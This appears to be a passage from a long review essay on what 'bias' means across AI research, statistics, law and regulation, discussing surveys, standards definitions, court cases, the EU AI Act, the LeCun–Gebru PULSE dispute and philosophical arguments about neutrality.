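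Ghosh and Wilson don't count them because a formula doesn't explain what is wrong with a high score. Suppose someone searches for pictures of chief executives. Hellström and colleagues note that only 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were women in 2018. If 100 results matched this, with 95 men and 5 women, the difference divided by the total would be 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Fifty of each would score zero, although the share of women would be ten times the actual figure. Equal numbers may be the better aim, but using the formula means assuming this without argument.

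Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, think this is a general problem, because people who call a system biased leave unstated what it is biased relative to. They think the problem is worse for chatbots, since open-ended writing often involves no decision to audit and no agreed standard. They would rather ask what position a model speaks from.

A definition in words is not always clearer than a formula. Chen and colleagues describe one type of bias as "the bias of evaluators that is affected by elements related to the content" of a text. Ghosh and Wilson quote this as a good example of a definition, but it explains only what influences the bias, not what a bias is.

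Ghosh and Wilson also looked at whether researchers treat bias as bad. They found 32 cases in which researchers said so explicitly, for instance by defining gender bias as "undesirable variations". For the other papers, Ghosh and Wilson inferred it mainly from efforts at "debiasing". That inference is reasonable for research on stereotypes but wouldn't work for statistics, where people correct an estimator for bias without disapproving of it morally.

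Of the 189 papers, 151 covered gender, 57 covered race or ethnicity, and 25 covered nationality. Researchers often explained that data sets with gender labels were easy to find, and 138 of the 151 papers considered only two genders. A paper that announces a reduction in "bias" may therefore have tested for one kind of bias between two groups. Ghosh and Wilson screened out most papers on other kinds of bias, so these counts don't show that "bias" usually refers to gender in AI research as a whole.

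### Has practice changed since 2020?

Researchers have complained about undefined bias since at least 2020. That year, *Language (Technology) is Power*, by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, reviewed 146 papers on social bias in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that researchers used "racial bias" for several different problems. One was the link Caliskan and colleagues had measured between African American names and unpleasant words. Another was that a program for rating the emotion in a sentence gave different scores depending on the names in it. A third was that filters for offensive language gave higher scores to tweets with features of African American English, which affects the people who write the tweets rather than the people they write about.

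Blodgett and colleagues compared the reasons researchers gave for studying bias with the methods they proposed. The reasons were vague or missing in 16 percent of the papers, and 32 percent showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on performance instead. Thirty papers expressed concern about the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to explain which behaviours are harmful, to whom and why.

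Ghosh and Wilson conclude that researchers didn't follow this advice, but their evidence is weak. They report in their abstract that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition came from the past five years, but in their introduction they give the figure as 74 of 136. Even the larger count doesn't establish a trend, because the direction depends on how many of all 189 papers were recent. The share without a definition would have fallen from 97 to 75 percent if 126 were recent, but risen from 69 to 94 percent if only 100 were. Ghosh and Wilson also found only three papers that explicitly referred to the advice when defining bias, but researchers can follow advice without citing it.

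In a more recent but much smaller survey, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) examined 20 papers from 2025 and found that a quarter had no concrete definition of bias. This figure is hard to compare with Ghosh and Wilson's because Bhandari chose the papers by hand and used a looser standard, describing some papers as defining bias when they equated it with worse performance on non-Western material. By a similarly loose standard, 61 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review, or 32 percent, would lack a definition because they gave only examples. Undefined use has clearly continued since 2020, but the difference between 32 and 25 percent is too small, in samples this different, to show whether it has become rarer.

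### Ambiguity and misunderstanding

The surveys examined what researchers wrote, but none tested whether other researchers misunderstood it. The best evidence of confusion comes from Li and colleagues, who found that some researchers measured a different kind of bias from the one they set out to remove. That mismatch is harder to dismiss as loose wording.

That confusion is between two kinds of group disparity. The surveys contain no comparable evidence that researchers mistake a bias term or a statistical bias for discrimination. The surveys by Li, Ghosh, Blodgett and their colleagues excluded most papers that use "bias" in those senses, so they were unlikely to find such mistakes. Jarrahi and colleagues included those papers but studied topics rather than individual misreadings.

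The surveys provide no evidence of what lay readers, such as loan applicants, understand by "biased", because specialists wrote these papers for other specialists. Ghosh and Wilson remark that a negative connotation among lay users is "not necessarily a bad thing", but this is their opinion, and they interviewed no users.

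## How the public, lawyers and regulators understand the word

Much of the writing on how the public understands "bias" is expert opinion. In 2011, the climate scientist Richard Somerville and the science communicator Susan Joy Hassol published a table in Physics Today of terms that mean different things to scientists and the public. For "bias", they gave the public meaning as "distortion, political motive" and suggested that scientists write "offset from an observation" instead. According to other entries in the table, the public takes "error" to mean a mistake and "manipulation" to mean illicit tampering.

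Somerville and Hassol had been compiling the list for years, but they don't describe testing it on readers. The climate debate may also have shaped the entry for "bias". Two years earlier, someone had published climate scientists' stolen emails, and accusations of data tampering followed, which made political motive an obvious suspicion. Someone reading about a bank's model might instead think first of race or sex.

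Interviews with twenty US residents about other climate terms, such as "mitigation" and "adaptation", give this sort of list some support. The participants tended to interpret a term by what it meant to them in other contexts. Seeing the term in a full sentence did not always help, because the sentences were complicated too.

### Evidence from other ambiguous words

Statistics teachers have studied such misreadings more systematically. Kaplan, Fisher and Rogness (2009), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Statistics*, listed 36 words they suspected of confusing students. "Bias" was on the list, but they tested only "association", "average", "confidence", "random" and "spread". In the first week of a university course, 67 students defined each word and used it in a sentence. For "confidence", 62 of the 66 who answered gave meanings like self-esteem or belief in someone, and one gave the statistical meaning.

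Three students defined "random" as selecting without bias. One of them wrote "to pick without bias" and gave the example "I randomly selected the color of my truck." Kaplan and colleagues could not tell what this student meant by "bias."

They also describe a 1991 experiment in which Durkin and Shire gave ten-year-olds sentences containing ambiguous words. When children misread a word in a mathematical sentence, they often chose its everyday meaning. They were much less likely to read a mathematical meaning into an everyday sentence. If adults do the same with "bias", they will more often mistake a statistical remark for an accusation than the reverse. However, this is a large extrapolation from a result about children and mathematics.

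Teaching helps more with some words than with others. Richardson, Dunn and Hutchins (2013), in *The Impact of Tutor, Extract and Word on the Correct Definition*, asked Australian students at the end of a one-semester course to define words in extracts from journal articles. Of the 1,825 definitions, 62 percent were correct in the statistical sense. Students found "significant" far harder than "association", and some gave it everyday meanings such as "important" and "meaningful". A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it may be unimportant. "Bias" was not among the nine words tested, but like "significant" it has an everyday sense that evaluates as well as describes, and that sense might be similarly hard to unlearn.

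Researchers have tested whether the name given to an AI system affects how people respond to it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, and found that the name of a decision-making system can change how lay people perceive it and how much they trust it. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) also ran two studies, in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, and their participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". These experiments are better evidence than a list compiled from experience that a single word can matter, but neither paper tested the word "bias".

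No published experiment appears to have directly tested what lay people understand when told that an AI system is biased. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Half the participants could read that a bank's model "has a bias of two percentage points" and the other half that it "overestimates risk by two percentage points on average", and all of them would then say whether the bank had treated anyone unfairly. For now, the belief that the public hears an accusation is based on dictionaries, expert opinion and analogies with other words. These all support the belief, so it is probably right, but they don't show how many readers misunderstand the word or whether a short definition would prevent the misunderstanding.

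### What opinion polls ask

Polls on AI and bias do not measure how people understand the word. The polling company Ipsos, for example, asks people in 32 countries whether they trust artificial intelligence "to not discriminate or show bias toward any group of people". In Britain, 38 percent said they did, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). The other 62 percent did not all say that AI is biased, because that figure includes people with no opinion.

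The question pairs "bias" with "discriminate" and mentions groups of people, so even a respondent who had never thought about the word would know that the question was about prejudice. We therefore can't tell from the answers what people would make of "bias" without those clues. Charts in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) show that Ipsos also asks whether respondents trust other people not to discriminate or show bias. This comparison is useful because low trust in AI means something different in a country where people don't trust each other either.

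*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 100 students on a vaguer statement, that AI or machine-learning algorithms can be biased. Of the students, 89 percent agreed and one disagreed. The statement is true in nearly every sense of "bias", including the statistical one, so their agreement does not show which sense they had in mind. A slightly more informative item stated that AI systems can learn "unintentional biases from real-world data". Since 86 percent agreed, most of these students seem to accept that bias does not require bad intentions. Asked how to address bias, 71 percent chose cleaner and more representative data and 70 percent chose regular audits. They evidently regarded bias as a fault to correct, although the question had already assumed that it was.

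Students may also know more about the subject than the people biased systems are most likely to harm. *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* describes workshops and interviews with 44 people from groups traditionally marginalized by race or class in the United States. The concept of algorithmic fairness was new to most of them.

General polls about AI are even less informative about bias, and their results depend on which answers respondents can choose from. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option. Every survey found more negative views than positive ones. Some of that worry may be about unfair decisions, but these answers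 don't separate it from worry about jobs or anything else.

### Definitions for engineers

Standards bodies define "bias" more mildly than most dictionaries do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly define it as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Barr and colleagues point out that AI systems need bias in this sense. A program that sorts offenders into those likely to reoffend and those unlikely to has to treat some differently from others. They call this "desired" bias, as opposed to the "unwanted" bias that can lead to unfair outcomes.

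Under the ISO/IEC definition, a bank's model is biased if it flags some borrowers and not others, so the definition covers all classification. It doesn't cover a simple case of statistical bias, in which the model overstates every applicant's risk by two percentage points, because that error affects all applicants equally.

The ISO and IEC definition also differs from a social-science definition that Lindloff and Siegert quote, in which bias is a preference that "prevents objectivity". That definition treats bias as a fault in itself, whereas ISO and IEC add the adjective "unwanted" to mark the fault. The adjective doesn't specify whose wishes count. For example, a bank might be happy with a model that overcharges people who rarely compare lenders.

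ISO and IEC define fairness separately from bias, as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Without the second condition, a bank that had always refused people from one district could claim to be fair because it was respecting an established norm. Barr and colleagues add that unwanted bias need not produce an unfair outcome, and that unfair outcomes can have other causes. A model can therefore be unfair even after an engineer has removed every unwanted bias from it.

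A 2022 publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts biases into three categories by source. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions, such as a bank's old habit of lending mainly in wealthy districts. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or from the model, and human bias comes from people's errors of judgment. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework adds that all three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate, and that bias is "not always a negative phenomenon". The framework's stated aim is to manage only "harmful bias".

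The ISO/IEC definition helps decide whether something is a bias, and NIST's categories help identify its source. Neither determines whether a particular bias is unjust.

### How a lawyer tells the senses apart

Lawyers need to know what an engineer meant by "bias" before they argue about it in court. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026), published in *Judicature*, distinguishes three senses for lawyers and judges. "Positive-tendency bias" is a leaning towards an intended result, as when autocorrect prefers "the" to "teh". "Statistical bias" covers inaccuracies in the data or the model. "Discriminatory bias" is harmful or unfair treatment of legally protected groups.

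One example of statistical bias comes from lawsuits, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or not, and a program learns from the labels. When a batch contains almost nothing relevant, junior lawyers tend to label some of it relevant anyway, because finding nothing feels like not doing the job. The program then learns from labels that err in one direction, which can cost a client money but doesn't discriminate against anyone.

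Emory and Grossman distinguish useful tendencies from unfair ones by imagining two identical dice weighted to land on six. A gambler uses one to cheat other players. A class of students makes the other after their teacher promises everyone a better grade for rolling sixes by any method. Emory and Grossman conclude that the difference lies in purpose, transparency and alignment with legitimate goals.

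These criteria explain the dice well but are less reliable for a bank or an employer. The students' die harms nobody because the whole class gains from it, whereas a loan or a job often goes to one person instead of another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which the article cites, an American power company openly required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for certain jobs. These requirements excluded black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it meant to discriminate, so openness and an acceptable purpose were not enough to make the requirements lawful.

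*Griggs* established what American lawyers call disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice has a discriminatory effect. The other main form of unlawful discrimination is disparate treatment, in which someone intentionally disadvantages a protected group. A lawyer who finds the word "biased" in an engineer's email has to work out whether it is evidence of either.

Suppose an engineer at a bank writes in an email, "The model is biased," and the borrowers' lawyer presents it as a confession. If the engineer meant that the model was too simple to fit the data, the email shows little more than that the model is inaccurate. If the engineer meant that reliable payers in group A were four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, the email could support a claim of disparate impact where the law allows one, though the bank might answer that it needs the model to control its losses.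 If the engineer meant that the model used membership of group A as a reason to refuse people, the email would suggest disparate treatment. A good lawyer would ask for the model's inputs and its error rates by group before arguing about the word.

Emory and Grossman write that lawyers who discuss a biased system mean the effects of its weights, not the bias term. This is good advice about usage, though the bias term can also affect decisions such as who gets a loan.

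Emory and Grossman's claim that "all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias" is more likely to mislead. A company that refused to hire women because a model accurately predicted lower ratings for them would discriminate without any statistical error. A source they quote in a footnote makes a similar point, that historical bias can arise "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". A judge who accepted the claim in the main text might wrongly conclude that an accurate model can't discriminate.

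Another footnote states that the COMPAS risk scores relied on factors including race and gender. The COMPAS questionnaire had no question about race, and Broward County scored women on the same scale as men. The mistake matters in law because a program that uses race as an input is open to a claim of disparate treatment, while one that only produces different results for different races raises the question of disparate impact.

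### Bias in European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, as Barr and colleagues note. One of the Act's introductory paragraphs recommends avoiding "unfair biases", which suggests that the drafters did not think every bias was unfair.

The EU AI Act's detailed duties on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models that judge whether people are creditworthy. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

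Article 10 thus identifies biases by their likely effects, which partly makes up for the lack of a definition. For example, a bank that deliberately overrepresented rural loans in its training data would have to check whether the imbalance was likely to cause one of the listed harms.

A bank can't compare its error rates across ethnic groups unless it knows its borrowers' ethnic origin, and European privacy law normally makes that hard to record. The Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. It also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how well it performs for the specific groups it will be used on. Reporting only accuracy could still hide a disparity, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of mistakes about them.

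None of these duties applies to banks yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for credit models and similar uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by separate EU safety rules start on August 2, 2028.

New York City has narrower rules for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. They require a yearly "bias audit" but, as Barr and colleagues observe, do not define bias. Instead, the auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a program selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 80 of 100 from group B, the result for A would be 0.50/0.80, or 0.625. The employer must publish this figure, but the rules set no minimum. An employer can therefore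 complete the audit, publish a large disparity and keep using the software, though it may still face a lawsuit under other laws.

The American federal government has used "unbiased" to mean truthful and ideologically neutral. President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White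 House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

Article 10 of the European law is mainly about what happens to people, while the American order is about the content of answers, so a model could satisfy either one and fail the other. It might give accurate, nonpartisan answers about history but rank women's job applications below men's, or it might rank applications fairly but include political opinions in its answers about history.

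The two ideas of being unbiased can also conflict over a single answer. Wang and colleagues' test of difference awareness includes a question about management analysts, for which the preferred answer is a greater effort to represent Black Americans. A federal official applying the executive order might well regard that answer as the ideological one. DEI is the only example of dogma that the order names, which makes this more likely and also weakens the order's claim to neutrality.

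The order's truth-seeking principle is easier to defend. It would also apply to the factual errors that some of Wang and colleagues' models made when told to be unbiased, so by the order's standard those models had become more biased.

### What a demand for "unbiased" AI could require

A law that required AI to be "unbiased" would, taken literally, be impossible to obey under several of these definitions. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it would forbid a bank's model from making any distinction between borrowers. If "bias" meant inductive bias, no model that complied could predict anything new. If the law required a model to satisfy every standard of equal treatment between groups, Chouldechova's equation shows that no imperfect model could comply when the groups default at different rates. Emory and Grossman quote NIST's conclusion that "zero risk of bias" is not possible. A law against statistical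 bias in an estimate could be obeyed, but it would outlaw some of the more accurate estimators.

A workable demand for an unbiased system must specify a reference standard. It could prohibit a bank from using ethnic origin to refuse loans, which an inspector could verify by checking the model's inputs for ethnic origin and close substitutes. It could limit a particular disparity, such as the gap in false positive rates. Or, like Article 10, it could require developers to look for biases with certain effects and address them. That approach suits systems with many uses, but it leaves a court to decide later whether the developer did enough. For a chatbot, a demand for factual accuracy can be tested wherever the facts are known, but before political neutrality can be tested, someone must decide which questions are political and what a neutral answer would be.

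Some corrections for bias carry legal risks. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which Emory and Grossman cite as a limit on race-conscious remedies, New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the candidates who did best were mostly white. The city said it feared a lawsuit over disparate impact. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. A law that required employers to remove bias without specifying the permitted methods would leave them with the same risk.

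Even a precise limit can have perverse results. If a law capped the gap between two groups' false positive rates, the bank could comply by wrongly flagging more of the reliable payers in group B, without helping anyone in group A.

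## Arguments for and against heeding the negative connotation

A statistician who writes "this estimator is biased" and a campaigner who writes "this bank's model is biased" both have to decide how much to care about what the word suggests to readers. Writers who heed its negative connotation explain the word, qualify it or avoid it. There are good reasons for and against doing so, though some of them support less than they seem to.

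### Reasons to leave the word alone

Every field gives some ordinary words technical meanings. Mathematicians call some numbers irrational without offending anyone, and statisticians were writing about bias long before anyone worried about the fairness of software. Readers who misunderstand a technical term can look it up, but only if they realize it is technical. A newspaper reader who sees "biased lending model" has no reason to suspect a technical meaning. AI researchers also have no single definition of "bias" to offer.

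Context usually makes the meaning clear. Readers are unlikely to think of prejudice when they see "add a bias to each neuron". Context helps less when both senses fit, as with the "popularity bias" that Stinson describes in programs that recommend films or music. These programs suggest well-known items more often than users' tastes justify. Engineers can treat this as a plain inaccuracy, but Stinson adds that it could also hide work made by and for minorities, so that its creators sell less and find it harder to fund anything new.

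Replacing the word would also make decades of research harder to find. Somerville and Hassol suggested that climate scientists use "offset from an observation", which suits a thermometer that reads two degrees too high but not inductive bias. A student who had learned only that phrase would struggle to find Mitchell's argument or research on bias and variance. This is a good reason to keep "bias" in technical writing, though adding an adjective wouldn't cause the same problem, because a search for "bias" also finds "statistical bias".

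Softer words can hide harm. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper about when people may call an algorithm biased, warns that removing the word's negative connotation could weaken a strong social norm against discrimination. For example, a bank would probably alarm fewer customers by admitting to "an asymmetry in false positive rates" than by admitting to bias.

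This may be the best of the four arguments, but it supports heeding the connotation. If the word's critical force is worth protecting, researchers have some reason not to weaken it by using the word for estimators and random walks. They can also avoid "biased" without softening their criticism. "The bank wrongly flags reliable payers in group A four times as often as those in group B" is more damaging than "the model is biased", and harder to deny.

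### Reasons to take it into account

Authors bear some responsibility for misreadings they can foresee. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they overlook a risk they should have noticed. Stinson applies this to people who build algorithms, but it also applies to people who write about them. A researcher who expects the public to hear an accusation, and still approves a press release headlined "Bank's model is biased" about a small statistical error, can't put all the blame on the readers. But Douglas's definition requires the risk to be unreasonable. Almost any term can mislead somebody, and nobody has measured how many people misread this one. The risk is tiny in a journal article about estimators, so researchers have little duty to guard against misreadings there.

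The connotation also encourages people to demand the removal of all bias. If bias is always bad, the right amount is zero, which no learning system can achieve. Most people who say "remove all bias" probably mean the unjust kind, just as people who ask for a safe car don't expect one that can never crash, but developers sometimes act on the demand more literally. When Wang and colleagues told models to be unbiased, the models started to produce denials of real differences between groups.

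Another worry is that engineers can use the neutral sense to dismiss a charge of injustice. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* points out that a measurement can be biased only relative to what it is claimed to measure. A score on the SAT, an American college admissions test, is an unbiased measure of how good someone is at taking the SAT, whether or not it reflects their potential. Similarly, a bank accused of bias could reply that its model is an unbiased guide to who repaid under its old terms, which might be true but wouldn't address the complaint.

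Giving up the neutral sense would not stop such evasions, because the critical sense also allows one. According to Stinson, people often answer complaints about algorithms by saying that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics is objective, so an algorithm can't be biased. They take "biased" to mean something like "prejudiced" and are right that an equation has no prejudices, but the complaint was about how the equation affects people.

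### LeCun and Gebru, June 2020

PULSE, the program behind the picture of Barack Obama that Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued about, also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and turned the boxer Muhammad Ali into a white man, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. These results are relevant to the dispute, even though it may look like a disagreement over how to use the word "bias".

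Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State University, tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI. LeCun replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased" and blamed the mostly white faces in the training pictures. Gebru was tired of this explanation and responded, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" (Synced, 2020). The argument grew so bitter that LeCun quit Twitter before the end of the month.

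Some of the trouble came from the wording. LeCun used "biased" in one sentence to describe both a dataset with too few dark-skinned faces and a program that makes faces white. The word "when" is also ambiguous, and Last Week in AI took LeCun to mean that the training data were the only source of the bias, which the tweet doesn't quite say.

They also seem to have disagreed about causes, which experiments can help identify. Anyone with suitable pictures could test LeCun's prediction about training the program on faces from Senegal. An analysis of part of the training set found far more white people than Black women, so LeCun was probably right about much of what went wrong in PULSE.

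However, the data are not always the cause of bias. Stinson's best example comes from the same summer. The UK had cancelled its school-leaving exams because of COVID-19, and officials used a program to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The program had every school's past results, but the way it used them was at fault. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the program could not predict one for anybody there, however good the pupil's own record. On average, grades fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose at private schools.

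Clearer wording or a better experiment would not settle who should have tested PULSE on darker faces, or whether its developers should have released it. Gebru had argued in a talk that fairness is "not just about data sets" or mathematics but also about society, and that engineers can't shy away from this. Stinson accordingly treats where a bias arises and who is responsible for it as separate questions. LeCun could have been right about where PULSE went wrong, and Gebru could also have been right that his explanation left out too much.

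Avoiding the word "bias" would have improved LeCun's tweet about PULSE, but it would not have prevented most of his dispute with Gebru. She objected to discussing harm as if it were only a matter of data, and she could have made almost the same objection if he had written, "PULSE makes everyone look white because it learned mostly from white faces."

### "Biased" as a moral demand

A campaigner who calls a hospital's software biased usually wants the hospital to change it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* treats such a statement as a moral demand and argues that people often have no right to make it. On this view, people who exercise power over others, for example by writing laws or guidelines or by organizing a protest, may demand something only if nobody could reasonably disagree that it is required; otherwise they are pushing people around. Disagreement counts as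 reasonable only if it would persist when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and had decent motives. The rule doesn't apply to a debate in a philosophy class, or to a chief executive who decides that the company's own product is too biased to sell.

The paper's main example is a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The program catches 97 percent of serious cases in an ethnic group called M and 100 percent in everyone else, while trained staff catch 90 percent in both groups. Patients in both groups therefore benefit from the program, but it creates a gap of three percentage points between them. People who value equality for its own sake will see something wrong with this gap, while people who think justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone will not. The paper considers both views reasonable and concludes that nobody should publicly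 accuse the program of bias.

The conclusion changes if the program catches only 89 percent of serious cases in M, which is 890 cases, ten fewer than the staff would have found. Every theory of justice the paper considers then gives grounds to object to using the program on everyone. Even a libertarian, who cares mainly about force and fraud, can say that doctors deceive patients who expect the usual standard of care.

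The paper uses such cases to define an algorithm as biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust by even the most permissive reasonable standard, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the injustice by shirking their responsibilities.

The paper is right that people who call a system biased often leave out the moral theory behind the charge. The obvious remedy is to state that theory, but the paper asks for much more. A campaigner might say, "You miss 3 percent of serious cases in M and none elsewhere, and I think equality requires you to fix that." The campaigner has hidden nothing, and the hospital can reply that it disagrees about equality, yet under the paper's rule the campaigner should still not have pressed the charge.

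The rule also restrains only critics, even though a hospital exercises power over its patients when it installs the program, as a bank does over its borrowers. Because the rule favors the least demanding theory whenever reasonable theories conflict, every moral doubt benefits whoever already runs the system. It is also doubtful that the rule could pass its own test, since many thoughtful people reject it. The paper can avoid contradiction by counting itself as scholarship, which it suggests may be exempt, but a government that wanted to put the rule into its guidelines could not use that exemption.

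The test's result also depends on who counts as reasonable. The test is meant to count a lender as biased if its program rejects black applicants but accepts white ones with the same risk. Some libertarians think such discrimination is permissible, and the paper argues that their view is probably unreasonable. Most readers will agree, but they will have judged the discrimination wrong before they applied the test. The accuracy condition is also a problem, because a model could meet it while correctly predicting lower ratings for women whose managers give them the worst assignments, provided it is equally accurate for men.

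People who call a system biased in order to get it changed should at least explain what they think is wrong with it, so that others can disagree.

### If every system is biased

People who think bias is universal raise a different objection to criticizing systems as biased. If every system is biased, calling one of them biased seems uninformative. This objection is close to Antony's Bias Paradox, which Antony put as a question in 1993: if nobody can get rid of bias, "what are we complaining about?"

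Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that a search engine that aims to rank pages by relevance can't be neutral. To be neutral, it would have to let no other value affect the ranking. Phillips-Brown argues that this is impossible because relevance has several dimensions, and nothing in the idea of relevance fixes how much each one counts. Suppose a child searches for "hurricane" out of curiosity. One page explains in detail how hurricanes form but then discusses forest fires and a little-known storm. Another barely explains hurricanes but covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, while the second covers more popular and more closely related topics. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these qualities, because relevance alone doesn't determine their weights.

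Choosing at random doesn't guarantee neutrality either. A news outlet might be able to interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six names, it treats the candidates equally, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first tosses a coin to pick the party and then draws a name, it treats the parties equally, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight.

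Phillips-Brown then separates two complaints. The first is that a system may fail on its own terms because its results depart systematically from its aim. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion because its search engine put Google's own shopping service at the top of the results and rival services on the fourth page or lower. Google said it ranked pages by relevance, and no plausible difference in relevance could explain so large a gap. This kind of bias is avoidable, so Antony's question doesn't apply to it.

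The other complaint is that values besides the system's aim affect its results. Sometimes they override the aim, as when a search engine buries a relevant story to protect a politician. That is also avoidable. Sometimes they only fill in what the aim leaves open, such as how much popularity should count. Some value has to settle this, so it only makes sense to complain about which one does. For example, if businesses with black owners are less popular, a company that gives popularity a high weight to save computing costs pushes those businesses down the page.

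This is a convincing reply to the claim that the word is uninformative. A simpler reply is that every estimate from a sample has some error, and people still want to know how large it is.

Phillips-Brown doesn't claim that either kind of bias is always wrong, or that a system without them is fine. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. A denial is relevant to the question, so a search engine whose only aim was relevance did not fail at that aim by ranking the page first. The problem was the aim itself, and Google later stopped ranking the page because it wasn't credible. Similarly, a bank whose only aim is profit may achieve it by overcharging people who have nowhere else to borrow.

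An operator might also try to escape criticism by choosing a convenient aim. Phillips-Brown partly addresses this by distinguishing what operators say a system is for from what they intend it to do. If a company promises relevant search results but secretly designs its search engine to protect one party, the engine does what the company intended, but the public can still hold the company to its promise.

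### The case for biased AI

Fabi and Hagendorff argue that developers should sometimes build biases in. They want developers to imitate human mental shortcuts and also to choose training data on ethical grounds. A self-driving car would learn only from safe and considerate drivers, and a language program only from people who use language well. They compare this to medical AI, where developers may let only experts label the images. They think talk of "debiasing" encourages a myth of neutrality, because neutrality is itself a value that people can dispute. They present these ideas as a tentative and partly speculative first step.

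Much of the argument for "biased AI" is sensible, but it could easily be made without the word "bias". Few people would mind if a car company left reckless drivers out of its training data, and the company could call this quality control. The phrase "biased AI" is striking because readers take "biased" as a criticism, though most of the argument depends only on the neutral meaning.

The negative connotation becomes useful where the proposal is riskier. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest that social media platforms could favour data from people with certain character traits, including traits connected with gender, education or living in a city. They acknowledge that social position, which is largely inherited and can reflect injustice, shapes the data people leave online. A filter meant to select for good behaviour could therefore select for well-off people instead. A reader who hears "bias" as a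 warning will ask who the filter would disadvantage, and somebody should ask that before a platform adopts it.

### The dispute over "subjective" in statistics

Statisticians have had a similar argument about the word "subjective" in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Critics call the choice of prior subjective and conclude that the method is unscientific.

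In *IMS Presidential Address*, Burdzy (2022) told the Institute of Mathematical Statistics to stop using "subjective" for any part of statistics. Burdzy distinguishes a "happy" subjectivity, the freedom to prefer jazz to rap for no reason, from a "dark" one that contaminates rational thought, and denies that Bayesian statistics has either. A statistician is not free to choose a prior for no reason. If she used Beta(7, 32) for a bank's default rate, an average guess of about 18 percent, the bank would want a better reason than that it was Tuesday and she was in a good mood. Burdzy says the method isn't dark either, because in practice Bayesians make every effort to keep such contamination out of their priors.

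Gong (2022), in *Sound the Gong in Defense of an Explicandum*, replied that a negative connotation isn't a sufficient reason to abolish a word, and advised keeping "subjectivity" and explaining it. Communities usually have good reason to ban a word only if it is obscene, offensive or otherwise threatening, and "subjectivity" is none of these. Gong also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate subjectivity from objectivity, since scientists have called two very different practices objective. Some draw a perfect specimen, leaving out the quirks of individual ones, which requires judging which features are essential. Others record every speck of dust, which avoids that judgment but preserves the faults of the instrument.

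Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, propose a third option, replacing "objective" and "subjective" with more specific words wherever possible. In place of "objective" they suggest transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. In place of "subjective" they suggest awareness of multiple perspectives and of context, and they add stability, which relates to both words. They object that people mix description with praise. For example, people call a method with no settings to adjust "objective" because it needs no personal decision, then present this as an advantage without showing that it is one. They think the pressure to look objective also leads researchers to hide the decisions they did make.

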